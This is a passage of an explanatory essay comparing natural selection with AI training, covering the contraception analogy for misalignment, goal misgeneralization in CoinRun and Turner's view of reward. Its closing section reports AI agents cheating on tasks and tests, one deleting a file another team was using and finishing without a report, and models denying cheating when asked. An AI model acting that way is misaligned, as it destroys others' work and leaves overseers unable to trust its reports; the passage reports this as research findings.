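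A more specific result concerns the replicator equation, which described the lizards' changing shares. Suppose type 1 makes up a share p of a population and has fitness f₁, while everyone else has fitness f₂. The slope of average fitness with respect to p is f₁ − f₂, so plain gradient ascent would change p at the same speed whether it stood at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Natural gradient ascent measures distance by how much a step alters the probability distribution rather than the parameter. Here that multiplies the slope by p(1 − p):

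rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₂).

This is the replicator equation for two types. p changes about 25 times as fast at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent, because a rare type has few members to reproduce.

In *Conjugate Natural Selection*, Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) extended this exact match, which mathematicians already knew about, to populations with too many types to track individually. They proved that, for these populations, natural gradient descent is the best approximation to the replicator equation that the available parameters allow. The replicator equation has no mutation, so a type with a share of zero can never return, but the approximation can bring it back. The theorem describes movement at each instant and allows fitness to vary over time, so it is compatible with either view of evolution's objective.

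In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer also adds a source of noise to the derivation of selection as ascent on log fitness. To keep the variation small enough for the mathematics, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of the lineage, which adds a random jump to each step. The changing environment is a separate source of randomness. A hot year can favour several heat-tolerance genes at once, the kind of correlated push that the commenter found missing from Sourbut's model.

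Grimmer also departs from the usual comparison by matching a genome to a network's starting parameters and learning method, and what an animal learns during its life to ordinary training. In a simple model, young birds learn to spot predators, and each mistake kills with probability ε. If a bird would make ten mistakes while growing up and ε is 0.05, its chance of surviving is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Selection therefore favours genomes whose birds learn quickly, as well as those whose birds end up knowing a lot. The limits of the earlier derivation, such as its restriction to asexual reproduction, still apply.

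### Training language models by mutation

Researchers can test how much the remaining differences matter by training the same language model with evolution strategies and with gradient-based reinforcement learning, then comparing the results. In evolution strategies, they make about 30 randomly altered copies of the model, score each one, and move the original's weights towards the changes that scored well.

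Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. Under evolution strategies, the model stopped improving at the puzzles after about 200 steps, but its score on an older common-sense test kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. That score stayed stable under the gradient-based method.

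Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with about four billion parameters on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or gradients. Both methods reached similar accuracy, but the model's score for general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 per cent with gradients. Its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with gradients. Evolution strategies also moved the weights 94 times as far as gradients did.

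Hoy and colleagues explain most of that distance as a random walk. Many changes to the weights make no difference to the score, so selection doesn't stop them from building up. If the model has d parameters and a step size of α, then after T steps with N altered copies each, the distance travelled should be about

√(α² × d × T/N).

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 400 and N = 30, this gives 173, which matches the measured distance. These changes resemble the neutral mutations in yeast.

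It is less clear whether they cause the forgetting. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that only a small part of the movement contributed to the gains, and that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They attributed the earlier results to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small training set. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues had both used only 200 examples per task. Overfitting also fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that weight changes predict forgetting poorly. Even so, two methods can reach similar accuracy with the same reward while changing other parts of the network differently, and a proof about their average direction would not reveal that difference.

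### Objectives that nobody wrote down

Fowler objected that nothing in nature represents fitness explicitly, and Byrnes was the commenter who replied with the rule for approximating 1/√x. That rule comes from Newton's method, a standard way of finding where a function g equals zero, which replaces y with y − g(y)/g′(y), where g′ is the slope of g. If g(y) = 1/y² − x, then g′(y) = −2/y³, and the new guess is

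y + (y³/2) × (1/y² − x) = y × (1.5 − x × y²/2).

The error 1/y² − x appears on the left and is simplified away on the right, but both sides give the same guesses. Byrnes also imagined a chip that makes exactly the same changes to a network as ordinary training without calculating the loss. It would produce the same network, so Byrnes saw no reason to care whether the objective was explicit.

An implicit objective leaves some ambiguity. Near the answer, the rule reduces both the distance between y and 1/√x and the error in 1/y², and the single line of code doesn't mark either as the real objective. If we allow any formula, the idea becomes empty, because any object would then count as having optimised something. Byrnes pointed out that, for any trained model M, we could define a function that equals 1 for M and 0 for everything else, and M would maximise it perfectly.

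Byrnes therefore suggested a middle course, in which we should be able to work out the objective fairly directly from how the process operates, without running it to see where it ends. The count of gene copies meets this requirement because it appears in the formula for an allele's share of the next generation, p_i × w_i / w̄, but "whatever traits end up spreading" does not, because we would have to wait to see which traits spread.

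Grimmer notes that the update rule determines how learning proceeds, whether or not anyone can state an objective for it. Reinforcement learning is partly similar. It aims to raise a model's average reward over all the answers the model might give, but the program never calculates that average exactly. It samples some answers and adjusts their probabilities according to their rewards. The important difference from evolution is that developers can replace the rule for awarding those rewards.

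### When developers replace the loss function

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the training of a language model after its first stage as a series of steps, each of which may damage what earlier ones achieved. A typical sequence is:

| Stage | Material | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A broad range of text | A higher probability for the word that comes next |
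| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | A higher probability for the word that comes next |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with one marked as better | A higher probability for the better answer relative to the other |
| Training on checkable rewards | The model's own answers | A higher probability for answers that pass a check |

Moving from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning changes only the data. The later stages also change the scoring rule, so the same output can score well in one stage and badly in another. Suppose 70 per cent of writers who mention a certain fact get it wrong in the same way. In pretraining, the average loss on that sentence is lowest if the model gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. If a later stage gives a reward of 1 for the truth and 0 for the mistake, the best probability for the mistake is 0. This change in scoring is much more like Sotala's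 example of rewarding AlphaGo for winning and then for losing than like anything that happened to the moths or the bacteria.

Natural selection has no equivalent change of stage, because it always works through the number of copies. We could still treat a new loss function as a new environment, as with the evolved circuits, but this describes the training less accurately because gradient descent adjusts a single network and makes no copies to count.

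However, the boundary between new data and a new loss is not always sharp. One method in *RL's Razor* gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that this is the same as sampling answers from the model, discarding the wrong ones and doing supervised fine-tuning on the rest. The reward for correctness then acts as a filter on the data, and the loss formula is still the one used in supervised fine-tuning.

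Later stages can also undo earlier ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* reports that training on a sequence of new tasks weakened models' general skills, instruction following and safety training. The full extent is uncertain because most studies test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in use, as *CapTrack* (2026) points out. Anyone who claims that a language model has departed from "its training objective" therefore needs to specify which stage's objective they mean, whereas an allele has only one count to depart from.

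### Selective breeding as a closer comparison

Developers choose the data as well as the loss function, whereas no one chose the environments in which humans evolved. A 2026 post on LessWrong argues that training is therefore more like selective breeding than natural selection. The post responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue from human evolution that gradient descent won't give AI systems the goals their makers intend.

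The post's main example is the dog. Over about ten thousand years, people bred wolves into animals that suited human company. Dogs respond to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the breeds that do were mostly bred for aggression. The post argues that we should judge dogs by how well they behave in the conditions people bred them for, not by whether they want to spread their genes in every possible environment.

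According to the post, gradient descent should work even better than breeding. Breeders must wait for useful variation to appear, while training adjusts every weight in response to every example. A language model can also represent and explain what people would want from an ideal companion, a concept that a dog's genome doesn't contain. The post acknowledges that understanding an intention is different from acting on it, and that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. For example, a model that learns to please its users may tell them their delusions are true.

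Selective breeding resembles the way developers set and revise their standards more closely than natural selection does. A breeder who selects dogs for hunting and later for calmness has changed the standard, much as a developer does between training stages.

But choosing a standard doesn't give anyone control over everything that changes with it. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, the model lost general knowledge even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. The post itself warns that a superintelligent dog might not want a world that people would like, and could replace its owners with better ones. Dogs are also weak evidence about the distribution-shift step in the "AGI Ruin" argument, because most still live with people who feed and control them, in conditions much like those in which their ancestors became tame.

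## Humans and contraception: whether people missed the target or the target moved

Unlike dogs, humans now live in conditions far from those that shaped them, and writers on AI safety most often illustrate this with contraception. Natural selection spread the genes of people who left many descendants, yet hundreds of millions of those descendants now use contraception. Some writers conclude that people missed evolution's target, while others conclude that evolution never had that target.

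### Sweet tooths and condoms

Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in 2007, using taste buds. When food was scarce, people who liked sugar and fat ate better and left more children, so the alleles behind those tastes spread. Taste buds are sensors connected to the brain's reward circuits, and they make people want more of what they have just eaten, regardless of whether it helps them have children. Where chocolate is cheap and plentiful, the same taste buds can make people ill. Borrowing a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, Yudkowsky concluded that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". They carry out the behaviours that selection produced, whether or not those behaviours still raise fitness.

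One reader objected that animals do maximise their expected fitness, but their expectations are out of date. The reader compared them to the chess computer Deep Blue, which we describe as trying to reach good positions even though it only executes instructions. Others replied that Deep Blue calculates how good its position is, whereas most animals never calculate their fitness. They also pointed out that if a person who decides never to have children still counts as maximising expected fitness, the theory doesn't rule anything out. Knowing that someone likes sugar is much more useful for predicting what they will do in a sweet shop than assuming they maximise expected fitness.

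In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection gave humans so many motives instead of just one, to raise their inclusive fitness. Part of the answer is that people had no concept of inclusive fitness until recently. They first thought of natural selection less than two centuries ago, and inclusive fitness is a newer and more abstract idea. Selection could attach drives to things brains could already detect, such as sweetness or a baby's cry.

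Nate Soares developed the argument in 2022, in a passage quoted at the start of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. In his account, our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not for the sake of their fitness, which they could not reason about. Humans eventually could, but they invented condoms instead of starting to choose meals and partners for the sake of fitness. Soares made this the central analogy for the sharp left turn, the expected point at which an AI system's abilities outgrow its good behaviour.

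Later that year, Soares offered thought experiments for people who still believed that humans maximise fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that does the same job for your genes more efficiently, and to make up for any loss of attractiveness to partners. A fitness maximiser would accept, but most people would refuse. Most people would also go on loving their children if the children somehow moved into bodies without DNA.

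Soares hopes this claim is uncontroversial, and he separates it from a stronger one, that the future would not be very good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Loving one's children and trying to spread one's genes usually lead to the same actions, but those actions diverge as people gain more options.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in "You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter 4 of their 2025 book. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter covers why an AI trained to be helpful might want the wrong things and how gradient descent differs from natural selection. One of its examples is sucralose, which tastes sweet but gives people almost no energy. Someone who knew only that early humans needed calories would hardly have predicted that their descendants would make a sweetener with almost none.

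The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that AI developers have advantages that evolution lacked. For example, they can test a system in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly inspect its workings. A defender of the book replied that evolution is only one step in its argument, which shows that the link between how a system is trained and what it wants is complicated. The defender said the book's pessimism also depends on separate premises, such as that some of the complications will be hard to notice or fix.

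### Family size before modern contraception

Sotala denies that moths or people had a single target, and also disputes the history in the contraception argument. According to Sotala, the argument assumes that the desire for sex led to children until contraceptives separated the two. Sotala replies that sex alone was never enough to pass on genes, because children need years of care to survive, and that people also evolved a desire to have children and a desire to look after them, including other people's.

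People could also limit the size of their families long before modern contraceptives. Sotala cites *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of child-rearing across cultures. It reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, whose children can start working young. One reader suspected that these were extreme cases, and we can't infer from them how common infanticide was among early humans.

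Sotala concludes that humans evolved to want many things and to weigh them according to circumstances. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning modern people to forager habits. If Hanson is right, the same weighing process produces today's small families. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children, so 78 per cent had or wanted them.

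A critic replied that infanticide is almost the worst possible form of contraception because the mother has already gone through pregnancy, which requires a lot of food and energy and can kill her. One German midwife recorded one maternal death in 350 births. The critic thought these burdens explain why contraception reduces births wherever it arrives, even though infanticide was always possible. Another reader pointed out that forager societies did not have the below-replacement birth rates now common in rich countries.

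Having fewer children can also raise fitness. Suppose foraging parents can have either one child or two close together. In hard conditions, an only child has a 70 per cent chance of growing up, and each of two has a 30 per cent chance. In easy conditions, an only child has a 99 per cent chance, and each of two has a 98 per cent chance.

| | Expected survivors from one child | Expected survivors from two |
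|---|---|---|
| Hard conditions | **0.70** | 0.60 |
| Easy conditions | 0.99 | **1.96** |

Parents who stop at one child do better in hard conditions and much worse in easy ones. Surviving children are counted the same way in both conditions, but the best family size changes. Sotala could therefore be right that people still weigh children against other things much as foragers did, while Yudkowsky is right that the result now scores badly.

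Having fewer children could in principle lead to more descendants in the long run, if those children grew up richer and better educated and so had more children of their own. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but small families led to fewer descendants in later generations too.

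### The sperm bank test

The same critic offered sperm donation as a cleaner test. Some donors have fathered hundreds of children. Another commenter estimated that sending a donation by courier costs about $125 and has roughly a 10 per cent chance of producing a pregnancy. That comes to about $1,250 per pregnancy, or $25,000 for 20. A man with two children who fathered 200 more this way would have about a hundred times as many as before. Men who read this can understand it at once, but hardly any become donors.

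Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks when humans evolved, so selection could not have favoured donating. On this view, we can explain why men don't donate without a theory about minds diverging from evolution's objective.

That explains why men have no specific urge to donate. But a man who wanted as many descendants as possible wouldn't need one, because he could work out that donating served his goal, just as someone who wants money doesn't need a specific urge to use a bank account. The example is therefore good evidence about the goals people pursue.

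It is weaker evidence about how much fitness men in general are giving up. Every child has one father and one mother, so if all men tried to donate, they could not all have hundreds of children. The hundredfold gain is available only while few men compete for it. As with the lizards, a strategy's success depends on how many others use it.

Cannell points out that a few people go to great lengths to have more biological children, and that some have even committed crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepts these as exceptions. They agree that individuals vary enormously, but disagree about whether the exceptions or the majority matter for the comparison with AI.

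### Eight billion people as a success

Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are evolution's great success. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, Cannell gives humans more than 10,000. Most individuals fail to maximise their fitness, but selection always works by trying many variants and discarding most of them, so on this view we should judge the result by the whole species.

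Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped reproducing as they became more intelligent. Nobody has found such ruins, but their absence is weak evidence if this kind of intelligence rarely evolves. Humans may be the only case, and they have had modern contraceptives for only a few generations.

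TekhneMakre's main objection under Cannell's post is that selection doesn't favour large populations. For example, gene A might make its carriers reproduce slightly more than their rivals but make everyone in the species reproduce slightly less, while gene B does the reverse. In a habitat with limited room, A would take over even if it drove the species extinct, and B would disappear. Cannell replied that selection between larger groups can protect against genes like A, but TekhneMakre answered that most selection happens within species.

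The earlier examples of trees and selfish mouse DNA support TekhneMakre here. The human population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion. An allele with a steady 10 per cent share would have gone from about 200 million copies to 1.6 billion, since each person carries two copies of most genes. Selection would have done nothing to it, because its share stayed the same. The shares of all the alleles at one place in the genome always add up to 100 per cent, so they can't measure how well a species as a whole is doing.

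Cannell regards contraception as a detail, because humans are doing well by any reasonable measure of evolutionary success. That is a fair answer to whether a new kind of mind wiped out what its maker cared about, since someone who cared only about the number of human genomes would be delighted with the past 10,000 years. But TekhneMakre argues that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that the extra copies of their genomes were a side effect. To see what people want, we should look at what they do once they are rich enough to choose.

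They also disagree about whether to count predictions about the future as evidence. TekhneMakre expects humans to score very low on fitness once they have more power, for example if they upload their minds to computers. Cannell calls it circular to support a prediction about AI with another prediction, and wants to use only the historical record. TekhneMakre replies that people's stated intentions are part of that record. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, a response to Cannell, accepts that human drives have produced billions of people but asks whether those drives work only in environments similar enough to the ancestral one.

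Minds in computers would also make the count less clear. If a person's descendants had no DNA, we would have to decide whether to count copies of molecules or of inherited traits. Contraception doesn't raise this problem, because a prevented pregnancy adds nothing to either count.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution's utility function, because evolution doesn't plan or have preferences about the distant future. TekhneMakre instead proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases in which a process selects strongly for one thing but produces an agent that tries to achieve another. This version of the argument doesn't require evolution to want anything.

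### Selection since the pill

The United Nations' 2024 estimates put world fertility at about 2.25 children per woman, down from about five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself when few children die. In a population where fertility stays at 1.5, each generation is about 70 per cent as large as the one before.

Selection requires differences in family size that are associated with genetic differences, so low fertility alone does not amount to selection. Researchers can now measure these associations.

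In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues studied a score that adds up the small effects of many gene variants linked to more schooling. Icelanders with higher scores had their first child later and had fewer children, even among people with similar schooling. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. That is fast for evolution, but the total change over the whole period was only about 0.08 standard deviations.

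In a 2022 study of about 410,000 British people, David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui found that genetic scores that predicted more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. The relationship reversed when they controlled for people's age when they had their first child, which suggests that much of the effect comes from starting families later. These scores reflect social conditions as well as biology, so the same variants might have had a different effect in a society where education did not delay parenthood.

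A 2023 study by Siliang Song and Jianzhi Zhang, who also worked on the yeast experiment, deals with contraception more directly. They used the UK Biobank, a database of about half a million British volunteers, to study gene variants linked to same-sex sexual behaviour. Earlier research had linked these variants to having more partners among people with only opposite-sex partners, which could once have meant more children. That could explain why selection had not removed the variants.

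Song and Zhang found that having more partners stopped predicting more children after the contraceptive pill arrived in the 1960s. The genetic variants they studied are now associated with having fewer children. The comparison can't prove that the pill was the cause, since much else changed in the same years, but contraception could plausibly have broken the link between partners and children.

These results are what we would expect if the objective is still the count of copies but the fitness landscape has changed. In the notation from earlier, W_e(g) for a genome that leads to more partners was higher when e did not include the pill. After people gained control over births, selection continued to favour variants associated with larger families, even though few parents were trying to spread those variants.

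Selection may eventually favour people who want more children, as several commenters predict. In a simple model without sex, an allele that gives its carriers 10 per cent more children than everyone else would take about 48 generations to rise from 1 to 50 per cent of the population, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. The pill has been available for fewer than three generations. Another commenter expects culture to change family size much faster than genes do, so the conditions favouring such an allele may not last long enough for it to spread.

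### What evolution trained

Quintin Pope accepts that human values differ greatly from inclusive fitness but denies that this tells us much about AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through the brain's learning methods and reward circuits, and that people then learned their values during their own lives. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one small change to the population per generation.

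Pope therefore rejects the view that humans are a system trained in one environment and then used in another. Someone who grows up in a modern city learns from modern experience throughout life. For Pope, a prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are two separate training runs of similar systems on different data, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently.

Pope's argument is a good objection to treating contraception as a simple case of distribution shift within one mind, because a person who has always known about condoms didn't learn their goals in a world without them. But their reward circuits did evolve in that world. Those circuits make sugar and sex pleasant today because both improved our ancestors' fitness, so there is still a mismatch between the genome's old environment and its new one. The argument changes which part of an AI system we should compare with the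 genome. The counterpart would be something like a learning method and a reward signal, which developers can choose, rather than the finished network.

Another LessWrong post, from January 2026, similarly argues that it is practically impossible for a genome to make every adult care about an abstract idea regardless of upbringing. Training adjusts the finished "brain" directly, so evolution's failure is weak evidence about whether training can succeed. The post also argues that people aren't as far from evolution's criterion as the argument from evolution suggests, because most want a future with people like themselves. A species that cared more about having babies might never have had an industrial revolution, or the population growth that followed.

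One reader found that last claim impossible to measure. We can measure how many babies people have, and the reader judged it far better than chance but far below the maximum. Another reader thought the comparison with evolution unnecessary, since evolution is just one piece of evidence for the underlying argument. In this reader's view, that argument is that we can't tell from a low loss how a system achieves it, so we can't infer much about its behaviour in new conditions without studying it further.

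The post accepts the weak conclusion from evolution that a process can select by some criterion and still produce something with other goals. Its strongest point is that we now have direct evidence about trained AI systems. Similarly, if we had detailed information about a particular war, we would use it to predict that war's casualties rather than rely on the average for all wars.

### How much the argument needs a constant objective

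The claim that humans have departed from the objective evolution trained them on, as in the "AGI Ruin" argument, requires a scoring rule that has stayed the same. It is easy to confuse with the claim that drives which used to raise fitness no longer do so. This second claim requires only old drives, a new environment and some way of counting children in both the old environment and the new one, whether or not we call that count evolution's objective.

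The discussion under Sotala's post centered on this difference. A commenter agreed that fitness is not "a single stationary thing" but denied that the alignment argument depends on a stationary environment. In self-play the environment changes constantly, and a system could still acquire drives that have unexpected results.

Sotala replied that people were using two versions of the argument. In the weak version, a behaviour can outlast the reason it evolved, so an AI trained to pursue a goal in one context may not pursue it in another. Sotala accepted this. In the strong version, humans now act in ways completely disconnected from what evolution selected for, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to become practically unrecognisable. Sotala thought this version does require evolution to have consistently optimised for one thing. If it hadn't, our current behaviour could result from inconsistent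 selection rather than a departure from evolution's target.

The commenter thought the argument needed only abstract drives, and that the weak version was enough for even a very sharp change in behaviour. For nearly all of history, nobody could have tried to eradicate a disease, and then people eliminated smallpox within a very short time by evolutionary standards. They didn't need a new drive to do this, because curiosity, altruism and the fear of death led to completely new actions once people understood how diseases spread.

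Sotala answered that people from the distant past would have understood and probably celebrated the end of smallpox. A warrior from an ancient tribe might despise office life, but we can still understand his love of courage and glory. Sotala thought we would generally be happy with an AI whose values carried over to new situations that well.

But this compares humans with earlier humans, who share most of their drives. In the argument about AI, the developers correspond to selection, not to the AI's ancestors. An AI could be recognisable to earlier versions of itself and still do things its developers never wanted. Whether human history is encouraging therefore depends on whether we match the developers' aims with the number of gene copies or with the particular drives that selection favoured.

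*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, depends on the same choice. The pessimist insists that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness alone. The optimist replies that we say farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness. By the same standard, the optimist argues, evolution optimised humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and they still want to do many of these things.

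The farmer comparison has the same weakness as Sotala's moth breeder, but the optimist has another reply that doesn't depend on it. Selection gives very sparse feedback, because it depends only on how many gene copies are passed on, not on the motives behind them. Developers can give feedback on billions of individual outputs, which leaves much less room for unexpected solutions. The pessimist replies that a system trained to look good to people would look good to them even if its goals were wrong.

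Selection has always favored genes that leave more copies, so a changing criterion can't explain why people don't pursue genetic fitness. If it could, a developer who trained a model on a consistent criterion could expect to do better than evolution did. People may not pursue fitness because selection gave sparse feedback, or because our ancestors had no concept of fitness for a drive to attach to. Neither explanation applies in the same way to a language model, which gets feedback on every word in pretraining and can already describe what its developers want.

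## Trained AI systems outside their training conditions

Nobody can rerun human evolution to see which conditions would have made people pursue their fitness, but an engineer can write down an AI system's scoring rule, keep it fixed, change the conditions and watch what the system does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay skilful in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal.

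### The agent that ran past its coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only way to earn points is to reach a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places without changing the reward. The agent still dodged and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

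Such an agent still touches many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the altered levels, against a baseline of 55.5 per cent for accidental contact. The small difference may only mean that training made the agent better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other games.

| Game | What earns reward | Training | Test | What the agent did |
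|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end |
| Maze | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reaching a yellow line | Yellow line only | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

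The agent's key collecting is the closest parallel to the human sweet tooth. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one was useful. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept collecting them after they had stopped being useful.

More varied training helped. When just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

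A two-weight model shows how so few levels could matter. Suppose an agent moves right when u × wall + v × coin is above zero. The wall is big and easy to see, so its input is 2. The coin's input is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so on ordinary levels u grows twice as fast as v, and the weights might reach u = 2 and v = 1. With the coin on the left, the total is 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent runs right, away from the coin.

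A training step on a level that rewards going left lowers u and raises v. Two such steps, each changing u by −1 and v by +0.5, give u = 0 and v = 2, and the agent then heads for the coin in both kinds of level. Ordinary levels barely change the weights once the agent succeeds in them, so they do little to counteract these steps.

### Did the agent fail to learn the objective?

Langosco and colleagues say the CoinRun agent failed to learn the intended objective and learned a different one, which they call its behavioural objective. To distinguish this from incompetence, they ask whether a goal explains the agent's path better than an arbitrary set of reflexes does. They tried the test on paths they had scripted in a small grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading steadily to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that wandered and got stuck.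 The calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

One could also say that the agent learned exactly what its training reinforced. Running to the right had brought it reward in every level it completed, and no level had rewarded it for going to the coin instead of the end wall.

Both descriptions fit the facts, because one compares the agent with the scoring rule and the other compares it with the landscape over the training levels. The scoring rule gives 10 points for the coin, so it distinguishes the two goals as soon as the coin moves. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" have the same average score over the training levels, so the landscape there doesn't distinguish them. An engineer who wants a coin-seeking agent should therefore change the levels rather than the scoring rule.

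The phrase "the agent's goal" may be too simple, because the training method uses two networks and they learned different things. The critic, which predicts future reward, learned to value the end wall. Its predictions were highest next to the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chooses moves, learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

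These games support the central step of the argument from evolution, that a fixed and simple scoring rule can produce a capable agent with some other goal. But the researchers could foresee which goals their levels failed to distinguish and add levels that did, a remedy that was never available in natural selection.

Training on a narrow task sometimes produces exactly what the task requires. In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist's example is a network trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock). Researchers who examined the network found that it had learned a real method for modular addition. The pessimist replies that this result is specific to one kind of training data, one kind of test and one search method, and doesn't justify a general expectation that networks will learn human values as well. CoinRun supports the pessimist, since changing 2 per cent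 of the levels changed what the agent learned.

### Reward as the size of an update

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the "optimization target" of a trained agent. The argument starts from what reward does in the training code. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, after the agent takes action a and receives reward R,

new θ = θ + η × R × (slope of log π(a)),

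where π(a) is the probability that the agent gave to that action and η is the learning rate. Suppose an agent jumps with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), θ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. If it jumps and receives a reward of 10, θ rises by 0.5 and the chance of jumping goes from 50 to 62 per cent. With a reward of 1, the chance rises only to 51 per cent.

In the equation, reward multiplies a change to the network. Turner concludes that reward "chisels" habits of thought into the agent, and that nothing in the equation makes the agent care about reward. If a robot gets reward after picking up litter, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. A commenter on Sotala's post makes the parallel with evolution explicit, writing that reward measures the size of an update, much as fitness measures the strength of selection in Sotala's account.

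Turner and Yudkowsky agree that a training criterion does not automatically become the trained system's goal. Yudkowsky concludes that developers can't install a goal by rewarding it, while Turner concludes that they should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe for an AI to maximise and think about which habits each reward strengthens.

One objection is that the argument covers only some kinds of agent. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that lead to a win, so winning is its target both in training and in play. Another reader thought the slogan conflated what the training algorithm optimizes with what the trained agent pursues. The algorithm does push expected reward upwards, whatever the agent pursues, so we should ask about the target of each separately.

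A third objection, which Turner now accepts, applies to language models. The 2022 essay assumed that an agent forms its values before it learns that reward exists, as children love their friends before they hear about the brain's reward circuits. But a language model has read about reward, tests and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so if thinking about the grader leads to better scores, training can strengthen that thinking from the start. Selection could not have strengthened thoughts about inclusive fitness in this way, because our ancestors had no concept of it.

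### Agents that cheat

Language models now often work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, and they sometimes cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

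Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 per cent. Because the rates vary so much, even between models from the same company, cheating can't be a fixed consequence of training on rewards.

A low cheating rate in one set of tests doesn't guarantee a low rate in others. Britain's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a separate study of 22 models, reports that strict instructions and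 a threatened penalty cut the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

A model that cheats may score very well under its training rule and still fail to do what the developers wanted. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly under the rule that had trained it, as people who use contraception do under natural selection's rule. Natural selection has no parallel to cheating, because the count of gene copies has no intention behind it for an organism to violate. For example, the *t* haplotype in mice damages sperm that lack it, but the extra copies it gains this way still count fully toward its fitness.

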